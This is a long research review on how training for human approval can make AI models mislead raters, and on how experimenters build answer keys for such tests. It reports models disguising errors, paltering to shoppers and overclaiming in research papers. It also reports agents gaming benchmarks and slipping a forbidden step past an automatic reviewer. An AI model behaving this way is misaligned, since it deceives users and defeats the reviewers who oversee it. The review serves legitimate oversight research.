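As with the APPS tests, a wrong answer key makes raters look more misled than they are. An incomplete key makes hurried raters look less misled if they rely on much the same checks as the tests, but it makes raters who look further seem more misled. If an experimenter used the SWE-bench tests to grade METR's maintainers, about 61% of the maintainers' verdicts on passing changes would count as mistakes, including every verdict based on a bug that the tests missed.

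A leak doesn't make the key less accurate, since a copied fix is usually a good one. The raters in the table also judge as well as before, and their false positive rate stays at 40%. But false trust drops to 11% because the model makes fewer mistakes, and this figure would not hold for new work, where the model has nothing to recall. Wen and colleagues compare only problems that a model gets wrong both before and after training, which gives some protection because it excludes any problem whose answer the model recalls.

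Gaming the tests affects a single set of results in the same way as incomplete tests, and the direction again depends on whether raters notice. It distorts comparisons over time more, because a model may learn to game the tests only during training. Suppose the model doesn't game them at first, but after training it gets ten bad changes past both the tests and most of the raters. The measured false positive rate would fall from 40% to 30%, although the raters were accepting as many bad changes as before. The experimenter might see no rise even if training had also made the remaining bad changes somewhat more persuasive.

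## Research work: substitutes for an answer key

The tests for a software change may be incomplete or wrong, but their results don't depend on who reviews the change. Research seldom has an equivalent. An AI agent can propose an experiment, run it and write up what the results mean, and often the only check is another researcher's opinion of the report. To find out how often such reports mislead people, experimenters need a substitute for the answer key. They can use expert judgment or the outcomes of finished projects, but both have worse faults than the answer keys for contest problems.

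### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. One plan is to let each generation of AI agents do more of the work of checking that the next generation is safe. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argued that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work.

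They place research tasks on a scale from the researcher Jan Leike, which runs from crisp to fuzzy. Experts can verify success on a crisp task and agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. For a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper implies, it is hard to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

Fuzziness does little harm to training when people can still judge the answers reliably. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people can tell at a glance, so their ratings are a reliable reward. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same class. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and they call these tasks hard to supervise.

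Adding raters can cancel out random mistakes, but not systematic ones. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no better than one person. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. Physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

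The delay was tolerable in physics, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may release it before any later experiment exposes the mistake. Researchers also cannot put a possibly dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They measure something safer, such as its answers to a test of honesty, and then judge what the result implies about the real situation. Bowkis and colleagues consider that judgment one of the hardest tasks to supervise.

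### Which errors survive training

Training for approval penalises an error only if a reviewer catches it, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. The harm depends on what happens to the errors reviewers do catch. Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 reports contain one error each. Twenty of these errors are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other 20 are hidden, and reviewers catch 10%. Training might teach the agent to fix its obvious errors, or only to disguise them.

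| | Before training | Obvious errors fixed | Obvious errors disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden errors | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 18 | 36 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 98% | 96% |

Whether an agent fixes its obvious errors or disguises them, a developer would see approval rise to about the same level, and reviewers would catch only a tenth of the remaining errors. But slightly fewer errors get past the reviewers than before if the agent fixes the obvious ones, and nearly twice as many do if it disguises them.

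Wen and colleagues' models came closer to disguising their errors. Their answers were correct about as often as before, but raters accepted more of the wrong ones. Faults in the training explain some of this. Approval training alone can leave more undetected errors than before only if some disguise of this kind occurs.

Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons that do not depend on disguise. An agent may make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model under study. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully.

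Reports that are each sound can also mislead when read together. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as one in ten. Someone who reads all ten could therefore end up far too confident, even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly.

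### Experts who know better than the raters

Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments on supervising such work. Most of them need a task that resembles hard-to-supervise research but has a known answer. One option is a task that specialists judge well and others judge badly, as in sandwiching.

For example, an agent might write 40 plans for testing whether a model answers honestly. In 20 of them, the same questions appear in the training data and the test, so a model could pass by memorising answers. A specialist soon notices this flaw, while someone from another field sees a careful plan with a sensible budget. The experimenter records the specialists' verdicts as the answer key, then gives the plans to non-specialists, with or without help such as a critic. Comparing their verdicts with the key shows how many of the 20 faulty plans they accept and whether the critic reduces that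 number.

This assumes that the specialists are right. A panel of physicists in 1880 would probably have agreed that light needs a medium, and an experiment that used their judgments as its answer key would have counted anyone who disagreed as misled. It would also have given the best score to whichever form of help led the most people to repeat the specialists' mistake.

A reader's comment on Bowkis and colleagues' argument gives a more recent example. In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did what the specification required. Engineers had been checking whether the automation met its specification, and outside human-factors researchers had to show that pilots could misunderstand what the automation was doing.

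The design also assumes that non-specialists fail for much the same reasons as specialists would when judging a more capable model. Specialists already know to look for repeated questions, but they may not know to look for mistakes that only an AI agent would make.

### Projects that have already finished

The other option is research whose outcome people know but the model does not, because the outcome was published after the model's training data ends. Suppose a team asks in March whether a method that makes a model honest in short conversations also works in long ones. In June, the team reports that the effect disappears after 20 exchanges. An experimenter gives the team's notes and code up to March to a model whose training data ends in January. The model predicts that the method will keep working and tries to convince raters who have not seen the June report. The experimenter can then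 use that report to check whether raters who believed the model were right to do so.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using such records to compare how well agents and people continue a project. They also suggest using weaker models whose training data ends earlier, since those models would find more of the finished projects new.

The experimenter must make sure the model doesn't already know the outcome. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes giving a model only a paper's title and list of authors and asking it to recall as much as it can. A model trained before the paper appeared can only guess, so its answers show how much anyone could infer from the title alone.

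Finished projects are also likely to be unusually clear-cut, because teams tend to abandon work whose results they can't interpret. Relying on finished projects therefore leaves out many of the cases where judgment is hardest. Even when the outcome is known, people can still disagree about what it implies, such as whether a failure after 20 exchanges makes a model unsafe to release, and that was the fuzzy part of the task.

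An outcome is an even weaker guide to what researchers should study next, because a proposal can differ from everything they go on to publish and still be better. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

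*TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, which requires no panel of experts. But researchers can cite a paper because it is fashionable or persuasive, so an answer key made from citations still depends on much of the human judgment it is meant to replace.

### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows how hard it is to make an answer key from expert opinion. It tests whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

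The label for each pair of proposals comes from a single researcher. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if that researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Without this filtering, agreement between researchers would have been close to chance. For proposals on the same question, researchers' first scores agreed with those from the other discussion pair only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. Only judgments made with strong confidence after discussion agreed clearly more often than chance, at 68%, and these were less than a fifth of the total.

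The recorded discussions help explain why. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. More careful reading would prevent the misreadings, and later experiments might settle the disputes about facts. But no answer key could correct a preference for a novel project over a feasible one, because that preference isn't a mistake.

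The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the labels, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers and about 41% for the lowest-scoring model. Baig and colleagues found a spread of about 19 points, which is what 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would typically produce, so the ranking of the models other than Fable 5 probably means very little. Fable 5 may have some real skill, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time.

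Some failures occurred because the models often focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, though the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, a gain of only about three pairs.

### How firm is a key that people match 77% of the time?

To estimate the 77%, Baig and colleagues compared each label with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. The two scores in a comparison often came from different people, who may use the scale differently, so Baig and colleagues think the figure is slightly too low. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on 85 usable pairs. From sampling error alone, the true agreement could be between about 68% and 86%.

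Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, and that the label and the comparison are equally reliable and make independent mistakes. Each would then be right about 87% of the time, by the calculation used earlier for pairs of proof graders. About 12 of the 92 labels would be wrong, so a perfect judge would match only 87% of them. The labels may be more reliable than this, because they come from confident researchers and the comparison scores may not have. If 95% of the labels are right, the comparison would need to be right only 80% of the time to produce the same agreement.

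Random errors on this scale would not hide a large effect on raters. In the worked example at the start, training raised the false positive rate from 40% to 66%. If 13% of the labels were wrong at random, an experimenter would measure a rise from 45% to 68%. An experimenter using a key like this could still miss a small effect, especially with so few pairs.

Shared errors do more damage, because checking whether researchers agree won't detect them. Baig and colleagues recruited all ten researchers from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and acknowledge that their views may not be representative. If the ten researchers all overrate a fashionable technique, they will agree on the wrong proposal. A model trained to please similar people could learn to propose that technique, and both the raters and the experts who set the key would approve. The experiment would then record the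 raters' approval as good judgment, even though everyone had been misled. An expert key can therefore detect persuasion only when it works less well on the experts than on non-experts.

### Researchers with a score to improve

AI agents did far better when they could measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and making unsupported claims. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, invented methods for training small open models out of each failure. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They trained with each method for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

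For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that achieves 90%, 60% and 0% scores 0, though its ordinary average is 50%. They also rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's general abilities. The best methods scored from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, with 82% for deception. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on another benchmark that the agents never saw.

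For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero.

The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but could not revise it after seeing its score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports an improvement on deception of 85% for the agents and 20% for people, but the paper's chart of these results compares the agents' best ideas with the average human idea.

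### What the measure changed

Opus 4.8, the model behind these agents, had done no better than chance on TASTE at picking the proposal that a researcher would prefer. It did not need that skill here because it had a score to improve, so it could try a poor idea, see the result half an hour later and move on. The agents also did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs that started from a human idea.

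An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, also gave its agents a score. After 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct labels. The experimenters could compute this score only because they had the correct labels.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured research judgment by its results instead of by experts' preferences. On eight open-ended problems in AI development, a model chose the experiments and interpreted them while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score. The size of this advantage is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

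The contrast with TASTE may arise because models are good at learning from experiments but bad at judging a plan in advance, or because the preferences in TASTE are a poor guide to which plans would succeed. Running both proposals in each pair would help to distinguish these explanations, but Baig and colleagues did not do so. Even if they had, many safety proposals would still have no agreed score.

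Agents can also exploit a score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the automatic reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. Using several benchmarks also mattered, because methods that agents developed against only one did not carry over to new tests.

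Even with this measure, the research still relied on judgment. Language models graded some of the benchmarks, so a method could in principle raise its score by making answers look better to the grader. People chose which tests would represent deception or sycophancy, and a model that scores well on them might still be dishonest in use. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

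People also have to understand what the agents did. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three such projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents often misunderstood the purpose of a task and raised its score without answering the question behind it.

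## What the experiments share and how far they represent open-ended work

The main experiments differ in where the right answers came from, what kept raters from finding them, and what pushed the model to mislead.

| Experiment | Source of truth | Rater's disadvantage | Trained against the rater or told to deceive? | Raters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY training | Careful readers' majority answer | Three minutes for a long story | Trained on imitations of human judgment | People | Right or wrong, with confidence |
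| APPS training | Hidden tests | Ten minutes for a program | Trained on two easy tests that imitate raters | People | Right or wrong, with confidence |
| QuALITY debates and consultancies | Careful readers' majority answer | Story hidden | Told to defend an assigned answer, right or wrong | People and models | One of two answers, with confidence |
| Debates on unfamiliar science | Specialised sources | No knowledge of the subject | Told to defend an assigned statement | People and models | One of two statements |
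| Explained exam answers | Exam key | Too little knowledge to check | Neither, though some explanations had to defend the answer | People | Right or wrong |
| Prover-verifier game | Final number | 45 seconds for people, less ability for the verifier | Trained against the verifier, and told to deceive in one role | A model in training, people afterwards | Right or wrong |
| Debate training on contest mathematics | Reference answer | Less ability than the model | Trained on the judge's verdicts | A model | Right or wrong |
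| METR's merge study | Projects' tests, compared with maintainers' judgment | None imposed | Neither | People | Merge or refuse, with a reason |
| TASTE | A confident researcher's preference | None imposed | Neither | Models, scored against people | Better of two proposals |

Apart from a ten-person pilot of the prover-verifier game, only the experiments in the top two rows combine human raters with a model that learned from a fallible reward and was never told to deceive. That combination is the closest to ordinary RLHF, and critics have found faults in both experiments. Nearly every verdict in the table is a choice between two options, whereas someone reading a research report usually has to decide how much of it to believe.

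### The case that the results carry over

Wen and colleagues tested only reading questions and short programs, but they expect their findings to extend to open-ended questions and larger engineering work. They argue that human ratings, and rewards built from them, have the same weaknesses there. They cite earlier research in which people missed subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. People can make these mistakes whether or not an answer key exists. Ratings in practice may be less careful than those in the experiments, since many come from anonymous website visitors who spend about a minute on each. Developers who read a few outputs as a check can be misled in the same way.

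Some evidence suggests that raters also show these habits when judging more open-ended answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people and language models produce errors together, found that evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations. The evaluators also reported an overwhelming workload, which may have made them rely more on these cues.

But the same weakness does not always produce the same result. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier model trained with a reward model built from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It learned to write longer and worse replies, yet they list it among the cases that did not mislead people. How far the effect extends to other tasks therefore depends on whether raters on those tasks notice what the model has learned to exploit.

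### Freer replies in *Machine Bullshit*

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations in which a reply can mislead without giving a wrong answer. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for its truth.

Liang and colleagues mainly used 1,200 simulated shopping conversations. The assistant has a list of each product's features, sometimes with gaps, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature. The researchers compared two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction. They took the trained models from an earlier study and do not say whether people or other models supplied the ratings.

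Each conversation had three versions of the assistant's list, which showed that the cheapest product had the requested feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or had no entry for the feature. A language model then read each reply and recorded what the assistant had claimed, which could be checked against the list. The table gives the share of replies in which Llama 3 8B claimed the product had the feature.

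| Assistant's information about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Over 80% of the trained model's replies received the top satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues describe as a 48% increase.

The model might have made more false claims because training had confused it about the products. To test this, the researchers asked it separately whether the product had the feature and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

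index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims to customers. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. (A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, so the sign of r matters too.) The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting what it knew, rather than lost track of it. They acknowledge that the probability of a single word may be a poor measure of what a model believes.

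They also looked for four kinds of misleading language that a list of features cannot detect. Empty rhetoric is fluent text with no substance. Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. The assistant's list showed that options A and C had HEPA filters but gave no filter type for option B. Before RLHF, the model named A and C and correctly said that C was cheaper, at $302. After RLHF, it recommended B, at $268, as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement". This recommendation leaves out that nothing in the list suggests B has the filter, though it is not strictly false.

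All four kinds became more common after RLHF. The researchers report the increases as percentages, apparently meaning percentage points.

| Kind of language | Shopping | Sales and advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

The increases outside shopping were much smaller, probably because the models had trained on shopping conversations. Many of the sales and advice prompts told the assistant to sell something with a known defect, such as a car whose engine misfires, which makes the overall amount of misleading language hard to interpret. But the instructions were the same before and after training, so they do not explain the increase.

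These four labels have no simple answer key, so another language model, o3-mini, assigned them from written definitions. To check its labels, Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people to judge 30 replies for each kind of language, with ten people judging each reply. People agreed only slightly. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the results ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

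The model's labels matched the majority's 70% to 90% of the time, but these figures can make the model look better than it is. The match was 83% for weasel words, but both the majority and the model found them in most replies, so random labels in the same proportions would have matched about 79% of the time. The model did match the majority in every case where at least eight of the ten people agreed. In a follow-up, 300 people read the model's reasoning first, and 89% to 96% then accepted its labels. This is weak support for the labels, because an argument for one side can also make people accept a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues partly recognise this when they warn that the reasoning probably influenced people.

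The researchers measured how well each customer's purchase turned out, which is a better check because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the reply. They estimated how much each of the four kinds of language lowered that result while holding the other three fixed, though a model still labeled the language. The estimated harm from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 after RLHF, while the harm from unverified claims stayed at about 0.5. Weasel words had a measurable effect only before RLHF, and empty rhetoric had none before or after.

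*Machine Bullshit* is good evidence that training for satisfaction can make a model's free-form replies more misleading. It is weaker evidence about expert work, because the customers were missing only one fact they needed, which the assistant had.

### Arguments that the experiments overstate the problem

Experimenters tend to choose questions that raters will get wrong. QuALITY's writers earned a bonus for questions that hurried readers missed, and Wen and colleagues kept only the most tempting wrong option and balanced the number of right and wrong answers. Models in ordinary use may be right far more often. Suppose raters accept 80% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. If half of the model's answers are wrong, 45% of the accepted answers will be wrong, but if only 5% of its answers are wrong, 4% of the accepted answers will be. Hard questions can therefore exaggerate how often people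 rely on a mistake, but they don't explain why raters caught fewer mistakes on the same questions after the model was trained.

The prover-verifier game tests whether a model can learn to mislead on easy questions. A prover rewarded only for a small verifier's approval got most grade-school problems wrong and still scored highly, so an automatic checker can be misled even on easy problems. People did better in a small pilot, remaining fairly accurate even on solutions written to fool the verifier. Difficulty may therefore matter more for human raters than for automatic checkers.

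Time limits raise a similar objection, because a rater who misses an error in three minutes might find it in thirty. Wen and colleagues did not vary their limits, so the size of this effect is unknown. In the first QuALITY debate experiment, raising the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference, but that range is narrow. Extra time would not have let judges read the story where they could not see it.

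Three minutes is also not obviously too short to represent open-ended work, where reviewers may have even less time relative to the size of the task. An ordinary reader needs five to ten times as long to read one of the stories. Anthropic's research agents put 800 hours of combined work into one project, so a reviewer who spent an eight-hour day on it would have 1% of that time. Checking usually takes less time than doing the work, but probably not a hundred times less.

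The strongest evidence for overstatement comes from the QuALITY training, where the model had too little of the story to answer most questions. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll restored the text and made other changes, training made the model much more accurate. The forum version of their re-analysis, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues argue that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They also describe their trained model as a model organism, meaning one built to study a problem, and call intention a matter of degree. This defence limits the result's relevance to developers who train on incomplete inputs.

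Other experiments show that a model can learn to mislead even when it has the facts. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, the model saw every mathematics problem in full and could reason privately about it, yet without a critic it learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers. *Machine Bullshit* compares cases with and without the facts in one experiment. False claims that a product had a feature rose by 56 points when the assistant knew the product lacked it, and unsupported claims rose by 64 points when the assistant had no information. Missing facts made the problem somewhat worse, but most of the increase occurred even when the assistant had the facts.

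Raters in many of the experiments also had to judge a single answer, whereas a manager can ask for an explanation or send work back. METR raises this point about its software study, where a second attempt might have fixed many of the problems the maintainers noticed. A second attempt would help less with problems they had not noticed, because a reviewer has to suspect a problem before asking about it.

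The debate experiments test more directly whether being able to ask questions helps judges. In one study, letting human judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference. Judges in the consultancies could also question the consultant, but those who chose the wrong answer had often failed to get the most important evidence from a dishonest consultant. Being able to ask again probably helps most in software, where a reviewer can point out a fault and then check the fix.

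### Arguments that the experiments understate the problem

An answer key detects only the kind of error it covers. It can check the final number in a math problem, but a research paper can report every number correctly and still claim too much. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which presents a team of AI agents that write and check papers, found this pattern in five papers that people audited by hand. For two tasks, the audit compared a paper by the team with one by a single agent. In these four papers, the auditors found one error among 559 numbers and five among 150 claims. The errors in claims typically arose because a paper stated a result for a wider class of methods or settings than the study had tested. The team's papers and the single agent's both averaged 1.5 errors, although the team produced about ninety times as much text while writing them.

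Four papers are a very small sample, but the results of a larger study are consistent with theirs. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined eight models on 100 research tasks and recorded overclaiming 625 times, omitted limitations 498 times and invented results 125 times. Errors like these could survive training on human feedback, which Bowkis and colleagues argue tends to leave the errors that reviewers are unlikely to catch.

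Even a correct number can mislead if the paper describes it wrongly. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers by nine agents that each attempted fifteen open research tasks. The papers often failed checks on whether the write-up matched the work, while checks for overt cheating, such as typing results directly into the code, almost never found any. For example, an accuracy figure may come from a real experiment, but on a different model or part of the data from the one described in the paper. The verdicts came from a single model judge, so the exact rates are uncertain.

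These studies count errors in reports but do not measure whether the errors fooled anyone. In the *ScientistCrew* audit, people found the exaggerated claims, though two raters disagreed about one of them. The results show what a right-or-wrong answer key would leave out, but not that raters would miss it.

Omissions are a clearer example because experimenters can create them on purpose. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI-written notes on conversations between doctors and patients. Their answer key was a list of the facts in each transcript, because clinicians' own notes in two public collections differed from the conversation in 7 to 11 material ways on average. They then built 500 pairs of notes, each with one intact note and one flawed copy. The copy left out a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other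 202.

Fox and colleagues then tested eight designs for a model judge. The judges scored the flawed copy below the intact note 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Unlike a false sentence, an omission leaves no text for a judge to check.

The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the two methods that did this still flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of complete notes. Making such a list is also easier for a consultation than for a research project, where the missing item may be an experiment nobody thought to run.

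This weakness may not extend to people. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors. In the studies that *One note in three* (2026) compares, omissions account for 54% to 86% of the errors that human audits found in these notes. That paper also cautions that such figures depend on the reviewer's standard. In one set of consultations, an automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. The evidence therefore supports the claim that simple keys leave out an important kind of error, but not the claim that human raters are especially bad at noticing it.

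Slanted framing can mislead just as an omission can, and *Machine Bullshit* tests this and measures the outcome. It would be hard to mark a reply wrong for recommending a vacuum cleaner that "may" have the right filter, yet after RLHF, paltering of this kind harmed customers more than unverified claims did. This is the best evidence that a true-or-false answer key can miss the most damaging part of a reply.

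Long work also gives errors more places to hide. Suppose each claim in a report has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and a reader catches 60% of wrong claims. The chance that at least one error gets past the reader is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.4)ⁿ,

where n is the number of claims. That is 8% for ten claims and 55% for a hundred. On the other hand, a longer report also gives the reader more chances to find a reason for doubt. With a hundred claims, the reader has a 70% chance of catching at least one error and may then read the rest more carefully.

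*ImpossibleBench*, the study of programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, gives some idea of which effect is larger. Model judges caught most of the cheating in short contest programs, but considerably less in software projects with longer code spread over several files. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the judges were not people. Still, experiments with one short answer at a time probably underestimate how much a reviewer of long work will miss.

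### The selection problem

Most of the experiments in the table use tasks for which developers do not need raters. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer with correct labels would train on them instead of relying on a judge. They name summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as tasks where better supervision matters most. Developers therefore tend to depend less on raters for tasks where the raters' errors are easier to measure.

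A thousand more contest problems would make the estimates for contest problems more precise, but they would not show how easily raters are misled on open-ended work, because every one would still have an agreed answer. Raters may be harder to mislead when a problem has an agreed answer, because a critic can point to a definite mistake and the rater can sometimes recalculate the result. Kenton and colleagues expect it to be substantially harder for a model judge to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when no objective answer exists.

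People can often judge clear writing reliably without an answer key. The concern is tasks that lack a key and also exceed the raters' ability or time.

Developers train leading models on mathematics and programming with verifiable rewards, so a study of those models' contest solutions mostly measures the effects of training on an answer key. Wen and colleagues found that models trained this way misled people much less than models trained on an imperfect reward. The same model might behave differently on a research plan, because its training for that kind of task had to depend on someone's opinion. Experimenters can reproduce that dependence by keeping the answer key out of training, as Wen and colleagues did in their main QuALITY runs and Kenton and colleagues did in their debates, but the tasks are still limited to ones with known answers.

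### Untidy versions of tidy datasets

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether tidy datasets make methods look better than they are. They studied methods for getting true answers out of a language model when nobody can reliably supply the correct labels. Their experiments did not involve human raters, but developers would want such methods for the same tasks on which raters are unreliable, and researchers evaluate both the methods and the raters on datasets such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

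Some of these methods, known as unsupervised elicitation, use no correct labels at all. An influential example comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It starts with unlabelled statements and searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. The score for a set of labels is

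score = α × predictability − contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two. On GSM8K solutions and on questions about common misconceptions, training on the labels this method found worked as well as training on the correct ones. It failed on a task designed to defeat it, in which the "better" of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to connect that preference with quality, and the method did no better than guessing.

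Canavan and colleagues replaced that method with one that needs less computation and that earlier work had found about as accurate. In it, a model labels some examples, is given those labels in its next prompt, and labels the examples again. They also tested probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. One kind looks for a pattern that gives opposite, confident scores to a statement followed by "yes" and the same statement followed by "no". Another is trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that what it learns about truth will carry over to harder tasks. The models were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

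The researchers first added features that a model might notice more readily than truth. For each GSM8K problem, the methods had to choose between a right and a wrong solution. When the researchers added a line saying that a professor had reached one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. These results fit the explanation that the methods follow whatever stands out most to the model.

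A collection of political statements gave a clearer result because each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for left-wing or right-wing leaning. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, almost every method gave answers that matched political leaning more closely than correctness. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes of one type. Similarly, most methods detected toxicity in news comments at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

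Canavan and colleagues next tested unbalanced training examples, since real collections are often unbalanced. Most computer commands, for instance, are harmless. The test used sequences of ten commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmful program. They measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 75%. The probe trained on comparisons of numbers never used those sequences, so the imbalance could not affect it. It reached 87% with the larger model but only 67% with the smaller one.

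On GSM8K, two types of unsupervised probe did significantly worse when every training solution was correct, but as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues had expected both extremes to cause problems and call this result surprising. Unbalanced data is therefore a risk, but it does not harm every method in every case.

Finally, they mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give right solutions very high scores, wrong ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. To measure this, the researchers calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from differences among the mathematics solutions:

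relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²].

G is the mathematics scores, P is the political scores, and μ is the average of each. If the two sets of scores have the same average and spread, the result is 50%. If the political scores vary only a tenth as much around the same average, it rises to 91%. Every method that didn't use correct labels for the task scored below 60%, including some that separated right and wrong mathematics well. These methods gave opinions and arithmetic about the same level of confidence.

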